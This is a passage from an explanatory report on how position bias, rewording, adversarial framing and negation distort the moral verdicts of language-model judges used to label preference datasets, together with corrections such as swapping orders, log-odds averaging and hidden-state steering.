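Dropping the pairs that disagree removes the position bias. The judge picks T in both orders with probability 0.33 and K in both with probability 0.12. The ratio of these probabilities is e^(2g), which doesn't depend on β but corresponds to twice the true gap. A reward model trained on the remaining labels will therefore rank the options correctly, but its preference probabilities will be too extreme.

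The larger problem for a moral dataset is that this treatment removes most of the real dilemmas but keeps the cases where nearly any judge would get the answer right. At the rates in the earlier table, it removes 57% of the pairs with no gap and 5% of those with a gap of 4. With a strongly biased judge, few pairs of any kind may remain. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave matching verdicts on only 92 of Zhang and colleagues' 1,000 pairs.

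The lost cases may also be the ones people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues compared their model's uncertainty about the verdict on each pair with how divided the eight human raters were. On a scale from 0 for unanimity to 1.10 for an even three-way split, average disagreement was 0.42 in the fifth of pairs where the model was most certain and 0.84 in the fifth where it was least certain. Part of this relationship arises because the model's estimates use the raters' labels. Still, it suggests that filtering out uncertain pairs would overstate moral consensus.

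When the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree, developers can keep the pair by labeling it a tie. If a tie counts as half a win for each option, the result is the same as averaging the judge's probabilities across the two orders, so the labels understate the judge's preferences slightly when the bias is small and severely when it is large. If the training method accepts only "chosen" and "rejected" labels, developers will probably drop the tied pairs anyway.

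A tie is also a moral claim. Someone could believe that telling the parents and keeping the confidence are equally acceptable in the doctor's case, but the judge didn't report that. The disagreement between the two orders shows only that the gap was probably small compared with the bias, or that one of the answers was a fluke. To learn whether a judge finds two options equal, developers have to offer a tie as an answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal this. A judge that picks T 60% of the time when it has to choose might call the pair a tie half the time if it could, or never.

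Soumik tested the tie rule against human labels on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. The rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Combining the rule with step-by-step reasoning and a list of scoring criteria raised agreement by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, and both gains remained significant after the correction. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and could have been due to chance. Swapping doesn't explain all of the combined gain, since step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 7.3 points.

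Averaging the log-odds gives the right answer in the T-K example and preserves the strength of the preference, so the doctor's case is recorded in the dataset as a 62% preference for T. The method needs the judge's probabilities, but many judges return only a verdict. Developers can estimate the probabilities by repeating the question, but if every answer is the same, the estimated log-odds are infinite. In that case, developers can average the probabilities instead, which is reasonable if the bias is small.

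The remaining treatment is to estimate β while training the reward model. The penalty for a label becomes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + β) if the chosen answer came first, and the same expression with −β if it came second. Because β accounts for the effect of position, the scores no longer have to. β is needed only during training, so the finished reward model still scores one answer at a time.

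This can work even if most pairs appear in only one order, but Cai and colleagues show that the comparisons must contain a loop in which the position terms don't cancel. A pair shown both ways is the shortest such loop. Three options can also form one, for example if the judge sees T before K, K before P (persuading the teenager to tell the parents) and P before T. Adding up the log-odds of the first option in each comparison cancels the gaps and leaves 3β. If every case has only two options, developers can swap a sample of the cases, estimate β from it and apply the estimate to the rest.

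To test the method, Cai and colleagues took five order-sensitive judges and discarded 95% of the verdicts from one of the two orders. A method that pooled the remaining verdicts and ignored order then predicted human choices much less accurately. The version with position terms stayed stable, even after the team added eight simulated judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of its content.

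The method's weak point is its assumption that a judge has the same bias on every pair. When Cai and colleagues simulated bias that varied considerably from pair to pair, the method's rankings became somewhat less accurate but remained better than rankings from the human labels alone. However, the simulated variation was random. If a judge's bias were stronger for long descriptions of medical cases, for example, a single β would correct those labels too little and others too much, and the remaining errors could be mistaken for moral opinions about medicine.

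### Whether agreement with people improves

A judge without position bias still has its own preferences, which may differ from people's. Position bias can also occur when a judge scores one answer at a time. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had judges read a single answer and choose a score from a list describing what deserves each score from 1 to 5. The judges favoured certain places in the list. If the order made no difference, each of the five places would get 20% of the choices. When scoring news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B leaned towards the first.

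Xu and colleagues then compared two ways of using ten verdicts per answer. One kept the list of scores in its usual order all ten times, and the other rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. Both average ten verdicts, so any difference comes from varying the order. They ran six judges on two sets of texts with human ratings, for 12 comparisons in total. Rotation improved the correlation with human ratings in eight and made no clear difference in the other four.

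The gains went mostly to judges with a strong bias. The correlation rose by about 0.08 for GPT-OSS-20B on both sets of texts. For GPT-OSS-120B, which used the five places almost evenly, it rose by about 0.02, and the rise on one of the two sets could have been due to chance. Random orders worked about as well as exact rotation, and three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the benefit of ten.

Even so, many decisions can change while the correlation changes only slightly. When Xu and colleagues used the scores to choose the best of several answers to the same request, reordering the list changed the winner for 15% to 41% of requests. A preference label records only the winner, so developers who check a judge's correlation with human ratings may overlook how much their labels depend on order.

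## How rewording a case changes moral verdicts

Two options have only two orders, so a developer can try both and average the results. Wording is harder to handle because there are countless ways to reword a moral case, and some of them change the case itself. This makes it easier to measure how often rewording changes a verdict than how often that change is a mistake.

### Retelling everyday dilemmas

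To measure the effect of wording, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was to blame. Four models read each post and blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. A fifth model rewrote the posts in 11 ways, which fall into three groups:

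- Surface edits removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather.
- Changes of point of view either retold the story in the third person or kept the first person but removed the forum's slang.
- Persuasive additions put in a sentence such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing".

A verdict flips if it differs from the model's most common verdict in three readings of the original post. These are the flip rates, along with the share of posts on which the three readings did not all agree:

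| Model | Three readings not unanimous | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the first column as the noise floor and conclude that the effects of surface edits mostly fall within it. But that column compares three readings of each post, which have more chances to disagree than two. Two readings of the same post disagree about two-thirds as often, or 5.5% of the time on average. For GPT-4.1 the rate is 2.6%, so surface edits probably did change a few of its verdicts. For DeepSeek V3 they made no difference beyond the noise.

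Changes of point of view had a much larger effect on every model, though the change of narrator may explain only part of it. The 24.3% combines third-person retellings (27.3%) with first-person ones (21.3%), in which the narrator stays the same. The answer options also changed. In the first-person version, for example, "You're the Asshole" became the milder "At fault", which may be easier to agree with. Flips towards blaming the narrator did outnumber flips towards clearing them, by about three to two.

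Persuasive additions to a case can contain evidence. For example, if a narrator admits to having reacted the same way before, a judge has some reason to blame them more. Other additions only express an opinion. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. When his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him.

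### Why divided cases flip most

The verdict that only the other party was at fault was the most stable, with a flip rate of 9%. The rate was 30% for verdicts that only the narrator was at fault, 51% for verdicts that everyone was and 54% for verdicts that no one was. These rates imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva report 12.4%, so the figures can't all be right. But blaming only the other party was also the most stable verdict when they changed the format of the question.

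As with position bias, a small change in wording is most likely to change the verdict in close cases, which also flip more often because of noise. A verdict that no one is at fault is especially easy to change, since a little more blame for either party is enough.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had the models judge 200 posts 15 times each to measure how divided each model's verdicts were. Their fitted curves predict that the verdict will flip after rewording 15–25% of the time, depending on the model, when disagreement is equivalent to a 98–2 split between two verdicts, and 35–55% of the time when it is equivalent to a 65–35 split. But a model with a 65–35 split would give different answers to the same question asked twice 46% of the time, compared with 4% for a 98–2 split. Noise alone could therefore explain most of the flips in divided cases. The effect of rewording is easier to see where the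 model was nearly certain, because those verdicts would rarely have changed otherwise.

### Rewording the question instead of the case

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested changes in how they asked for a verdict, keeping the text of the dilemma the same. They asked for the verdict before the explanation, asked for the explanation first, or moved the instructions to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model. Across 1,200 texts, the verdicts from these formats matched only 67.6% of the time. On posts in their original wording, the verdicts from any two formats differed 22–28% of the time.

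They conclude that the format of the question matters more than anything else they varied. That may be true, but the flip rates from the format and rewording tests are hard to compare, because the format test used a larger share of cases whose verdicts flip easily. Its 1,200 texts contained equal numbers of the four main verdicts, while over half of the verdicts in the full collection blamed only the other party.

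Reasoning before answering raised the share of texts that received the same verdict in all three formats by only 1.4 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.7 for DeepSeek.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested older models on dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, and even smaller changes affected their answers. Changing the symbols that separate the instructions from the scenarios changed 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, and renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20%. These figures include some noise, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6.

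Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions of the question in only 12.6% of cases, and three smaller models did so in at most 1.3%. Some versions swapped the options or their labels. If each version had changed answers at random, only about 2% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers would have stayed the same throughout. Different versions must often have changed the answers to the same cases, as we'd expect if the options are much more evenly matched in some cases than in others.

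Oh and Demberg also show that a model's habit of choosing one label can look like a moral preference. An earlier study's scenarios put the option that saved more people under "Case 1" three times out of four. Llama 2 7B tended to answer "Case 1", so it seemed to favour saving more lives. When the labels were "(A)" and "(B)", it nearly always chose "(B)", and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

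### Framings aimed at the rejected option

The rewordings so far were mostly meant to be neutral. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, instead wrote framings to favour the option a model had rejected. Their test, FRAGILE, contains 24,070 decisions between two options, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. It uses three framings:

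- Value-tinted narration retells the scenario so that it emphasises a particular value. A post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate".
- A temporal slice describes the rejected option by its short-term effects and the chosen one by its long-term effects.
- Narrative vividness turns the rejected option into an action scene, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

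For comparison, Hwang and colleagues measured how often a plain paraphrase changed the decision. These are the flip rates for moral dilemmas, with the paraphrase rates in brackets:

| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 38.0% (14.3%) | 33.4% (12.4%) | 42.6% (13.1%) |
| Temporal slice | 11.5% (15.5%) | 9.9% (13.2%) | 26.1% (13.3%) |
| Narrative vividness | 12.9% (12.7%) | 9.6% (8.8%) | 12.5% (9.2%) |

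Only value-tinted narration had a clear effect on all three models. Temporal framing affected Qwen, and vividness did little more than a paraphrase.

Hwang and colleagues report a headline average flip rate of 28.6% across all four domains. This matches the average for Llama alone, while Mistral and Qwen averaged 21.9% and 32.3%. Medical triage, where temporal framing changed 55–79% of decisions, raises these averages. But urgency is one of the main considerations in triage, so a description that makes one patient's need sound more immediate arguably changes the case.

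The framings also all pushed against the model's first choice, while the paraphrases had no particular direction. The gap between their effects shows how easily a motivated writer could change a model's decision. Ordinary differences in how people describe a case would probably have a smaller effect.

### Changing a model's hidden states

Hwang and colleagues' remedy, VALIGN, works partly inside the model. As a language model reads, each layer of its network represents every word as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The hidden state at the last word leads to the answer. VALIGN changes it about two-thirds of the way through the network, in three steps:

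1. Find a value direction. The researchers ask the model what values it bases its decisions on, and tell it to set aside urgency, vividness and emotional pull. They take the hidden state at the last word, remove variation due to style and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction w.
2. Find the framing directions. For many scenarios, they subtract the hidden state for the original wording from the hidden state for a temporal or vividness framing. They then find the four directions that account for most of the variation in these differences, v₁ to v₄.
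3. Adjust the hidden state for each new case. They repeat the instruction to set aside urgency and emotion, add a multiple of w to the hidden state h, and remove everything that lies along the four framing directions:

h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σ(h* · vᵢ)vᵢ

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with w = (1, 0), a single framing direction (0, 1) and α = 3. A plain description at (2, 5) and a vivid one at (2, 9) would both end up at (5, 0). Later layers would receive the same last-word state for both, although they could still use the hidden states of earlier words. That state would also lose any other information along the framing direction, such as the case's actual urgency.

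The following flip rates cover all domains and framings:

| Treatment | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Instruction to be objective | 50.7% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| System prompt about values | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| VALIGN | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

Telling the models to be objective made their verdicts flip much more often. Hwang and colleagues explain that such prompts also shifted the models' answers to the original wording, and their results support this explanation. With the instruction, Llama's flip rate rose from 40% to 53% for value-tinted framing, from 30% to 53% for temporal framing and from 17% to 46% for vividness framing. These higher rates are close to the 50% expected if the model chose between two verdicts at random, so the instruction seems to have disrupted its decisions in general, whatever the framing.

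A different instruction, telling the models in the system prompt to rely on their values, did help and achieved nearly all of VALIGN's improvement for Qwen. The changes to the hidden states added about 8 percentage points for Llama, 3 for Mistral and 1 for Qwen.

Prompting also worked in *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026), which had models consider the opposite wording of a question and then revise their answers. This reduced the difference in bias between wordings by 92% on a test of social stereotypes. However, the correct answer to every question in that test was "unknown", so a model could become consistent by learning to be cautious, and moral dilemmas rarely have a similarly safe answer.

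More stable decisions were not always more accurate. Each role conflict has a designated correct answer, based on how strong each obligation is. With value-tinted narration, VALIGN reduced Mistral's accuracy on these conflicts by 19 points to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Llama's accuracy fell by 5 to 14 points, depending on the framing, while Qwen's rose by 1 to 17. On triage cases, accuracy rose for all three models, though sometimes only slightly.

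Newer models have replaced all the models in these experiments, so the exact flip rates are a poor guide to current models. Developers still have to decide which changes of verdict count as errors.

### Whether a frame can reveal a reason

In *Frame It Again* (2020), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to value the same act differently under different descriptions. This challenges the usual view, made famous by Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on human framing, that equivalent descriptions must get equal verdicts. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who has to sacrifice his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail to Troy. The sacrifice seems better than failing his people when it is described as obeying the goddess Artemis, but worse when it is described as murdering his daughter. Bermúdez argues that Agamemnon can rationally hold both valuations, even though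 he knows the act is the same, because each description brings out a real reason.

A defender of invariance can reply that the reasons for and against an act don't depend on how it is described. Once Agamemnon is aware of both reasons, he should weigh the goddess's command against his daughter's life and reach one verdict. This seems right for preference labels, since a dataset can't usefully record the sacrifice as both better and worse than staying at home. If he still can't decide, a tie or a graded label would be more accurate.

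But Bermúdez's point still matters for collecting labels. A person who reads only one description may miss a reason that the other makes obvious. Showing annotators both descriptions before they answer would fix this. Penalising a model for giving two different verdicts wouldn't, because the penalty doesn't show which verdict leaves out a reason.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a mere frame. Hwang and colleagues treat vivid language as irrelevant, while Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, treat vivid suffering as morally relevant. Sauter and Schirmer took 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and added a stated benefit of breaking it, added a vivid description of suffering, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision maker. They averaged results over several question wordings and both orders of the options. Most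 of the 22 models became more likely to choose breaking the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

The 132 people they surveyed moved in the same direction, by 12 points for close relationships, 11 for suffering and 8 for benefits. This doesn't prove that people should react this way, but many moral views hold that we owe more to our families than to strangers, and a constraint that required the same verdict in both cases would contradict those views. The vivid descriptions are harder to classify, because "terrified screams" may tell the reader how much someone is suffering, or may only make suffering the reader already knew about harder to ignore.

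### Deciding whether two wordings are equivalent

A good judge has to respond to changes that matter morally and ignore those that don't. In a February 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues call for tests of whether models can do this. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, gives an example from the project. Deceiving your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want test questions in which researchers can change both kinds of detail. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that many existing tests are too easy in this respect because the scenarios already highlight the morally important features.

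A consistency constraint should cover only the Monday-or-Tuesday kind of change. Developers could use the following test before admitting a pair of wordings as equivalent:

1. Give each wording to a different reader and have them list who did what, what each person knew and intended, how likely each outcome was and what alternatives there were. Reject or rewrite the pair if the lists differ on anything that could matter morally.
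2. Show both wordings to people with different moral views. Ask whether anything that differs between them could justify a different verdict, and reject the pair if anyone can name such a reason and still stands by it on reflection.
3. Mix in some pairs that differ in one important fact, without telling the reviewers. If they often approve these, their other approvals aren't worth much.

The first step has separate readers because people easily miss differences between texts they expect to match. Two reviewers checked 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten posts and agreed that every one kept the core conflict. But one reviewer found unintended changes in 19 rewrites and the other in 8, and only one rewrite was on both lists. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing the point of view can affect how responsible someone seems, or how clear their intentions are.

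An example from FRAGILE shows why the third step is needed. In the original case, sacrificing a child could prevent a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization". The value-tinted version calls the disaster "certain and absolute" and the sacrifice the only way to prevent it. Hwang and colleagues present this rewording as preserving the facts, and it received the highest possible quality score. But it changes a possible disaster into a certain one, a difference most people would want to know about before deciding to kill a child.

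Here is how the test would probably treat some common rewordings:

| Change | What only one version tells the reader | Admit the pair? |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctor" to "physician" | Nothing | Yes |
| "Killed" to "murdered" | That the killing was wrongful | No |
| First person to third person | That the story comes from someone involved | Only if the retelling says whose account it is |
| "Harmful ideology" to "contested idea" | That the post does harm | Only if both versions quote the post |
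| "Might happen" to "will happen" | That the outcome is certain | No |

Changing the narrator changes more than the wording. In a first-person post, "she screamed at me for no reason" is one side's account of an argument, but a neutral third-person retelling presents it as fact. A careful judge might doubt the first version and accept the second, so different verdicts could both be reasonable. Adding "according to him" to the third-person version would remove most of the difference.

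Value-laden descriptions cause trouble when they replace the facts. A moderator told only that a post contains "harmful ideology" has a reason to remove it, while one told only that it contains a "contested idea" doesn't. If both moderators can read the post itself, each phrase only adds the narrator's opinion of it. A model whose verdict still changes with the phrase is probably reacting to that opinion.

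The test will reject some equivalent pairs, but losing a few training examples does less damage than admitting a pair that isn't equivalent.

### What a wrongly admitted pair teaches

Suppose a developer treats the two versions of the disaster case as equivalent, but annotators refuse to sacrifice the child 80% of the time when the disaster might happen and 40% of the time when it certainly will. The log-odds of refusing fall from 1.4 to −0.4, a drop of 1.8. A model trained on these labels without a consistency constraint would learn to lower the log-odds of refusing by that amount when the disaster is certain.

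If the developer requires the same answer to both versions, and each has the same number of labels, the best fit is a 60% chance of refusing in both cases. This is 20 points too low when the disaster is only possible and 20 points too high when it is certain. The model's weight on certainty falls from 1.8 to zero.

The damage can spread to other cases if the model represents certainty similarly in them. After training on many such pairs, the model may treat a drug that might kill a patient much like one that certainly will. The flip rate on the admitted pairs still falls to zero, so the consistency check records an improvement.

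To catch this, developers can hold back from training a third version of each case in which one important fact changes. If a model's chance of refusing the sacrifice no longer drops when the disaster becomes certain, training has made the model insensitive to a fact that mattered to the annotators.

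## Negated moral questions and what logic requires of the answers

Negating a question changes its meaning in a known way, unlike rewording a case, and logic determines which pairs of answers are consistent. But the rule depends on the moral word in the question, and a check that applies the wrong rule will flag consistent answers as contradictory.

### Which answers fit together

In the doctor's case, most moral views treat telling the teenager's parents as either required, optional or forbidden. Telling them is permissible if it is required or optional, and impermissible if it is forbidden. "Permissible" and "impermissible" are therefore contradictories, meaning exactly one of them is true of any act.

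"The doctor should tell the parents" and "the doctor should not tell the parents" are contraries, which means they can't both be true but can both be false. The first is true if telling is required and the second is true if it is forbidden, so both are false if it is optional. "Better" and "worse" are also contraries, since neither is true of two options that tie.

| Pair of questions | Yes to both | No to both | Constraint |
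|---|---|---|---|
| Is telling the parents permissible? Is it impermissible? | Contradiction | Contradiction | Exactly one yes |
| Should the doctor tell them? Should the doctor not tell them? | Contradiction | Telling is optional | At most one yes |
| Is it permissible to tell them? Is it permissible not to? | Telling is optional | Contradiction | At least one yes |
| Is telling them better than keeping the confidence? Is it worse? | Contradiction | The options tie | At most one yes |

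The paired questions about which option is more acceptable and which is less acceptable follow the same logic as the last row.

Some philosophers would dispute parts of the table. Those who believe in genuine moral dilemmas think a doctor could be obliged to tell the parents and also obliged not to. Others think two options can be so different that neither is better, yet they aren't equally good. These views mainly affect hard cases, which are common in moral datasets.

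Ambiguous negation in everyday English is a more frequent problem. "I don't think the doctor should tell them" usually means that the doctor should keep quiet, but taken literally it leaves telling them optional. An annotator who answers "no" to "Should the doctor tell them?" could mean either.

Suppose 30 annotators out of 100 think telling the parents is required, 50 think it is optional and 20 think it is forbidden. Then 30 will say yes when a developer asks whether the doctor should tell them, and 20 will say yes when the developer asks whether the doctor should *not* tell them. A developer who treats the two questions as contradictories will count the other 80 as in favour of telling. Support seems to jump from 30% to 80%, although none of the annotators has contradicted themselves. Averaging the two figures gives 55%, which hides that half the annotators think the doctor may do either.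 Offering "required", "optional" and "forbidden" as answers would avoid the problem.

### Agreeing that someone should or should not

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested how 16 language models handle the second pair in the table. Eight were US commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four were Chinese, and four were small open models that anyone can download. The 14 dilemmas came from medicine, finance, law, the military, business, education and science. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with one of four proposals:

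- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

Each model judged each proposal 30 times, for about 27,000 responses in total. Elkins and Chun then put the responses on a common scale. Agreeing with the first or third proposal counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing with the second or fourth. These are the endorsement rates across all 14 dilemmas:

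| Proposal | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| They should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| They should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

Two models also gave the same verdict less often when the proposal was that someone should not act (59% of the time) than when it was that they should (73%). A developer who combines several models' labels could therefore find a consensus with one wording but not the other.

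Only the first two rows test negation alone. The fourth proposal also changes the third's "even if" to "if", and someone who rejects it may be defending the daughter's treatment more than the robbery. Elkins and Chun accept that the fourth proposal changes more than the negation, so the 100% in the last row shouldn't count as a failure to understand "not".

Their main measure, the Negation Sensitivity Index, is the highest endorsement rate minus the lowest. It is 0 if the framing makes no difference and 1 if a model always endorses the act in one framing and never in another. They rank the models using all four proposals, so despite its name the index measures sensitivity to framing in general. Scores range from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 to 0.86 for two of the small models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.71.

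Noise alone puts the index above zero, because the highest of four measured rates will nearly always exceed the lowest. Elkins and Chun estimate this effect and subtract it. The correction lowers Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.18 to 0.07, but the other scores fall by about 0.05 or less.

### Why the direction of the error matters

The index does not measure direction, so Elkins and Chun add a signed measure, p₀ + p₁ − 1, where p₀ is the probability that a model agrees that someone should act and p₁ is the probability that it agrees they should not. The measure was −0.54 for the small open models, −0.08 for the US models and +0.16 for the Chinese ones.

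A coherent judge agrees with "should" when the act is required and with "should not" when it is forbidden. For this judge, p₀ + p₁ is the probability of finding the act either required or forbidden, which gives:

p₀ + p₁ − 1 = −P(optional)

A negative value can therefore be coherent. We would expect the small models' figures from a judge who found the acts required 24% of the time, optional 53% and forbidden 23%.

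A positive value is incoherent unless the judge takes "should" to mean something weaker, such as "may". The Chinese models agreed with "should" 37% of the time and with "should not" 79% of the time, which adds up to 116%. Random errors can't explain this, because giving the wrong answer a fixed share ε of the time multiplies a coherent judge's value by 1 − 2ε, which shrinks it but keeps its sign. The Chinese models' swing of 16 points is therefore a clearer violation of logic than the small models' much larger swing of 53.

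Averaging over dilemmas can hide violations, because positive and negative values cancel out. In the robbery case, the US models' endorsement rose from 40% to 98% when the proposal was negated, a value of −0.58. In the medical cases, commercial models' endorsement fell from 41% to 7%, a value of +0.34. The US models' overall score of −0.08 is therefore weak evidence that they handle negation well. Calculating the measure separately for each model and dilemma would be safer.

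### "Forbid" and "not allow"

People also reject both sides of a question. *Positive vs. Negative*, a study of question wording in online voting guides, describes a survey experiment that Rugg published in 1941. Half the respondents were asked whether public speeches against democracy should be forbidden, and 54% said yes. The other half were asked whether such speeches should be allowed, and 75% said no. At most 25% were therefore willing to allow them, so the shares for forbidding and allowing add up to at most 79%, at least 21 points short of 100%. Later studies on subjects such as X-rated films and salt on icy roads had mixed results. Some found the same asymmetry, but others found no effect on some questions.

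"Should be forbidden" and "should be allowed" are contraries, although "forbidden" and "allowed" look like contradictories on their own. Someone with no opinion about what the law ought to do can reject both "should" statements without contradiction. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* supports this explanation with four experiments on 1,008 German adults, in which the asymmetry between answers to the two wordings came from indifferent respondents who endorsed neither statement.

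*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* offers a different explanation. Its experiments suggest that people hold much the same attitude whether the question says "forbid" or "allow", but translate it into "yes" or "no" differently. If so, the asymmetry comes from the wording and doesn't show that people find the question open. Under either explanation, a dataset builder who records "no, don't forbid it" as "allow it" will sometimes record an opinion the respondent didn't express.

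### Whether the models found the acts optional

Elkins and Chun acknowledge that "should" and "should not" are contraries, so a language model could also reject both out of indifference, but they argue that this makes no practical difference here. Two people read 198 of the responses, including the models' written reasoning, and sorted them by their position on the act. They classed 110 as opposing it, 64 as supporting it, 12 as uncertain, 11 as refusing to answer, and only one as treating the act as permissible but not required.

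This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before writing a paragraph of reasoning. A model that treats an act as optional has to disagree with both proposals. It may then give reasons for or against the act without mentioning that either choice would be fine. The single response shows how rarely the models stated this view under a forced choice, and it may understate how often their answers reflected it.

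Still, 23 responses hedged or refused despite the forced choice, so more responses would probably have called an act optional if the models had often judged it to be. Few people would say that robbing a store, planting evidence or cheating in an exam is optional, so Elkins and Chun are probably right about those cases. They are less clearly right about the pacifist parent in poverty who must choose between a well-paid job making weapons and a badly paid one, because "it's up to them" is a natural answer there. Offering the models three classes would settle the matter.

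The written reasoning is better evidence against the charitable reading. Of 102 responses that counted as endorsements on the common scale, 39 (38%) did not actually endorse the act, and in 25 of these the reasoning opposed it. For example, a model could disagree that the repairman should not rob the store and then explain why robbery is wrong. The prompt did not specify what the models were agreeing or disagreeing with, so some may have used "disagree" to express disapproval of the robbery.

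The small models did this most. Their decision contradicted their reasoning in 32% of the coded responses, compared with 4.5% for the US models and 3% for the Chinese ones. So the rise from 24% to 77% probably doesn't mean that negation made the small models favour robbery, or that they thought robbery was optional. Elkins and Chun's estimate of real endorsement across all the models, based on the human coding, fell from 34% with "should" to 26% with "should not". These estimates are rough, since the sample contained only nine apparent endorsements of a plain "should" proposal.

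A developer who kept only the "agree" or "disagree" would label many of these responses wrongly. Using another language model to read the reasoning helps only partly. GPT-4o mini recognised support and opposition nearly as well as people did, but its scores imply that it correctly identified none of the 24 responses that were uncertain, refused to answer or called the act optional.

Models also mishandle negation in questions where "optional" is not a possible answer. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models factual questions about law, medicine and finance in plain and negated forms, such as whether a person's legal problem is a question about courts. Models with good average accuracy could still get every version right in almost none of the cases. That standard is harsh because each case had more than 50 yes-or-no versions. A model with an independent 95%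 chance of answering each version correctly would pass only about 6% of the time. But the result shows that a model can give conflicting answers to questions that involve no moral uncertainty.

### Reasoning and randomness

Reasoning before answering seems to make models less sensitive to negation. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 on the Negation Sensitivity Index without reasoning and 0.20 with it, a reduction of 57%. In a companion paper, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), Elkins and Chun report a similar improvement for Grok but smaller gains for other model families, and in some dilemmas reasoning made a model less consistent. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of a model may also differ in their training, so reasoning might not explain the whole improvement.

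The companion paper covers 23 models and reports similar endorsement rates. For the small open models, the rate rose from 29% to 80% when the proposal was negated. The paper is not an independent replication, since it uses the same dilemmas and many of the same models.

Elkins and Chun also argue that the inconsistency isn't due to random sampling, because it didn't fall when they set the temperature to 0. In the companion paper, the average index rose from 0.67 to 0.80, but a difference of this size could easily be chance. Setting the temperature to 0 can also raise the index without changing a model's underlying preferences. If a model endorses an act 60% of the time in one framing and 40% in another, the swing is 20 points. At temperature 0 it always gives its most likely answer, so the swing becomes 100 points. A simulation in the main paper is more convincing. It showed that all 16 models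 scored higher than they would have if framing made no difference and only noise varied their answers.

### Leaning towards "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) is the earliest large comparison between models and people on this point. Its four studies looked for omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing, and yes-no bias, which is a preference for either "yes" or "no" whatever the question.

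A single question can't separate them. If a model answers "no" to "Do you tell the parents?", it may favour inaction or it may just favour "no". Asking about the other course of action tells them apart, treating silence as the inaction:

| Judge | Do you tell the parents? | Do you stay silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers inaction | No | Yes |
| Leans towards "no" | No | No |

These questions constrain the answers more than questions with "should" do. The doctor may think both courses of action are permissible but still has to take one, so exactly one answer must be "yes".

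The judge in the top row passes the check. Omission bias doesn't violate negation invariance, and on some moral views, causing harm is worse than allowing it. Deciding whether a preference for inaction is a bias or a principle requires an ethical argument or a comparison of the model with people.

Cheung and colleagues made that comparison. In their first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and several models judged 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

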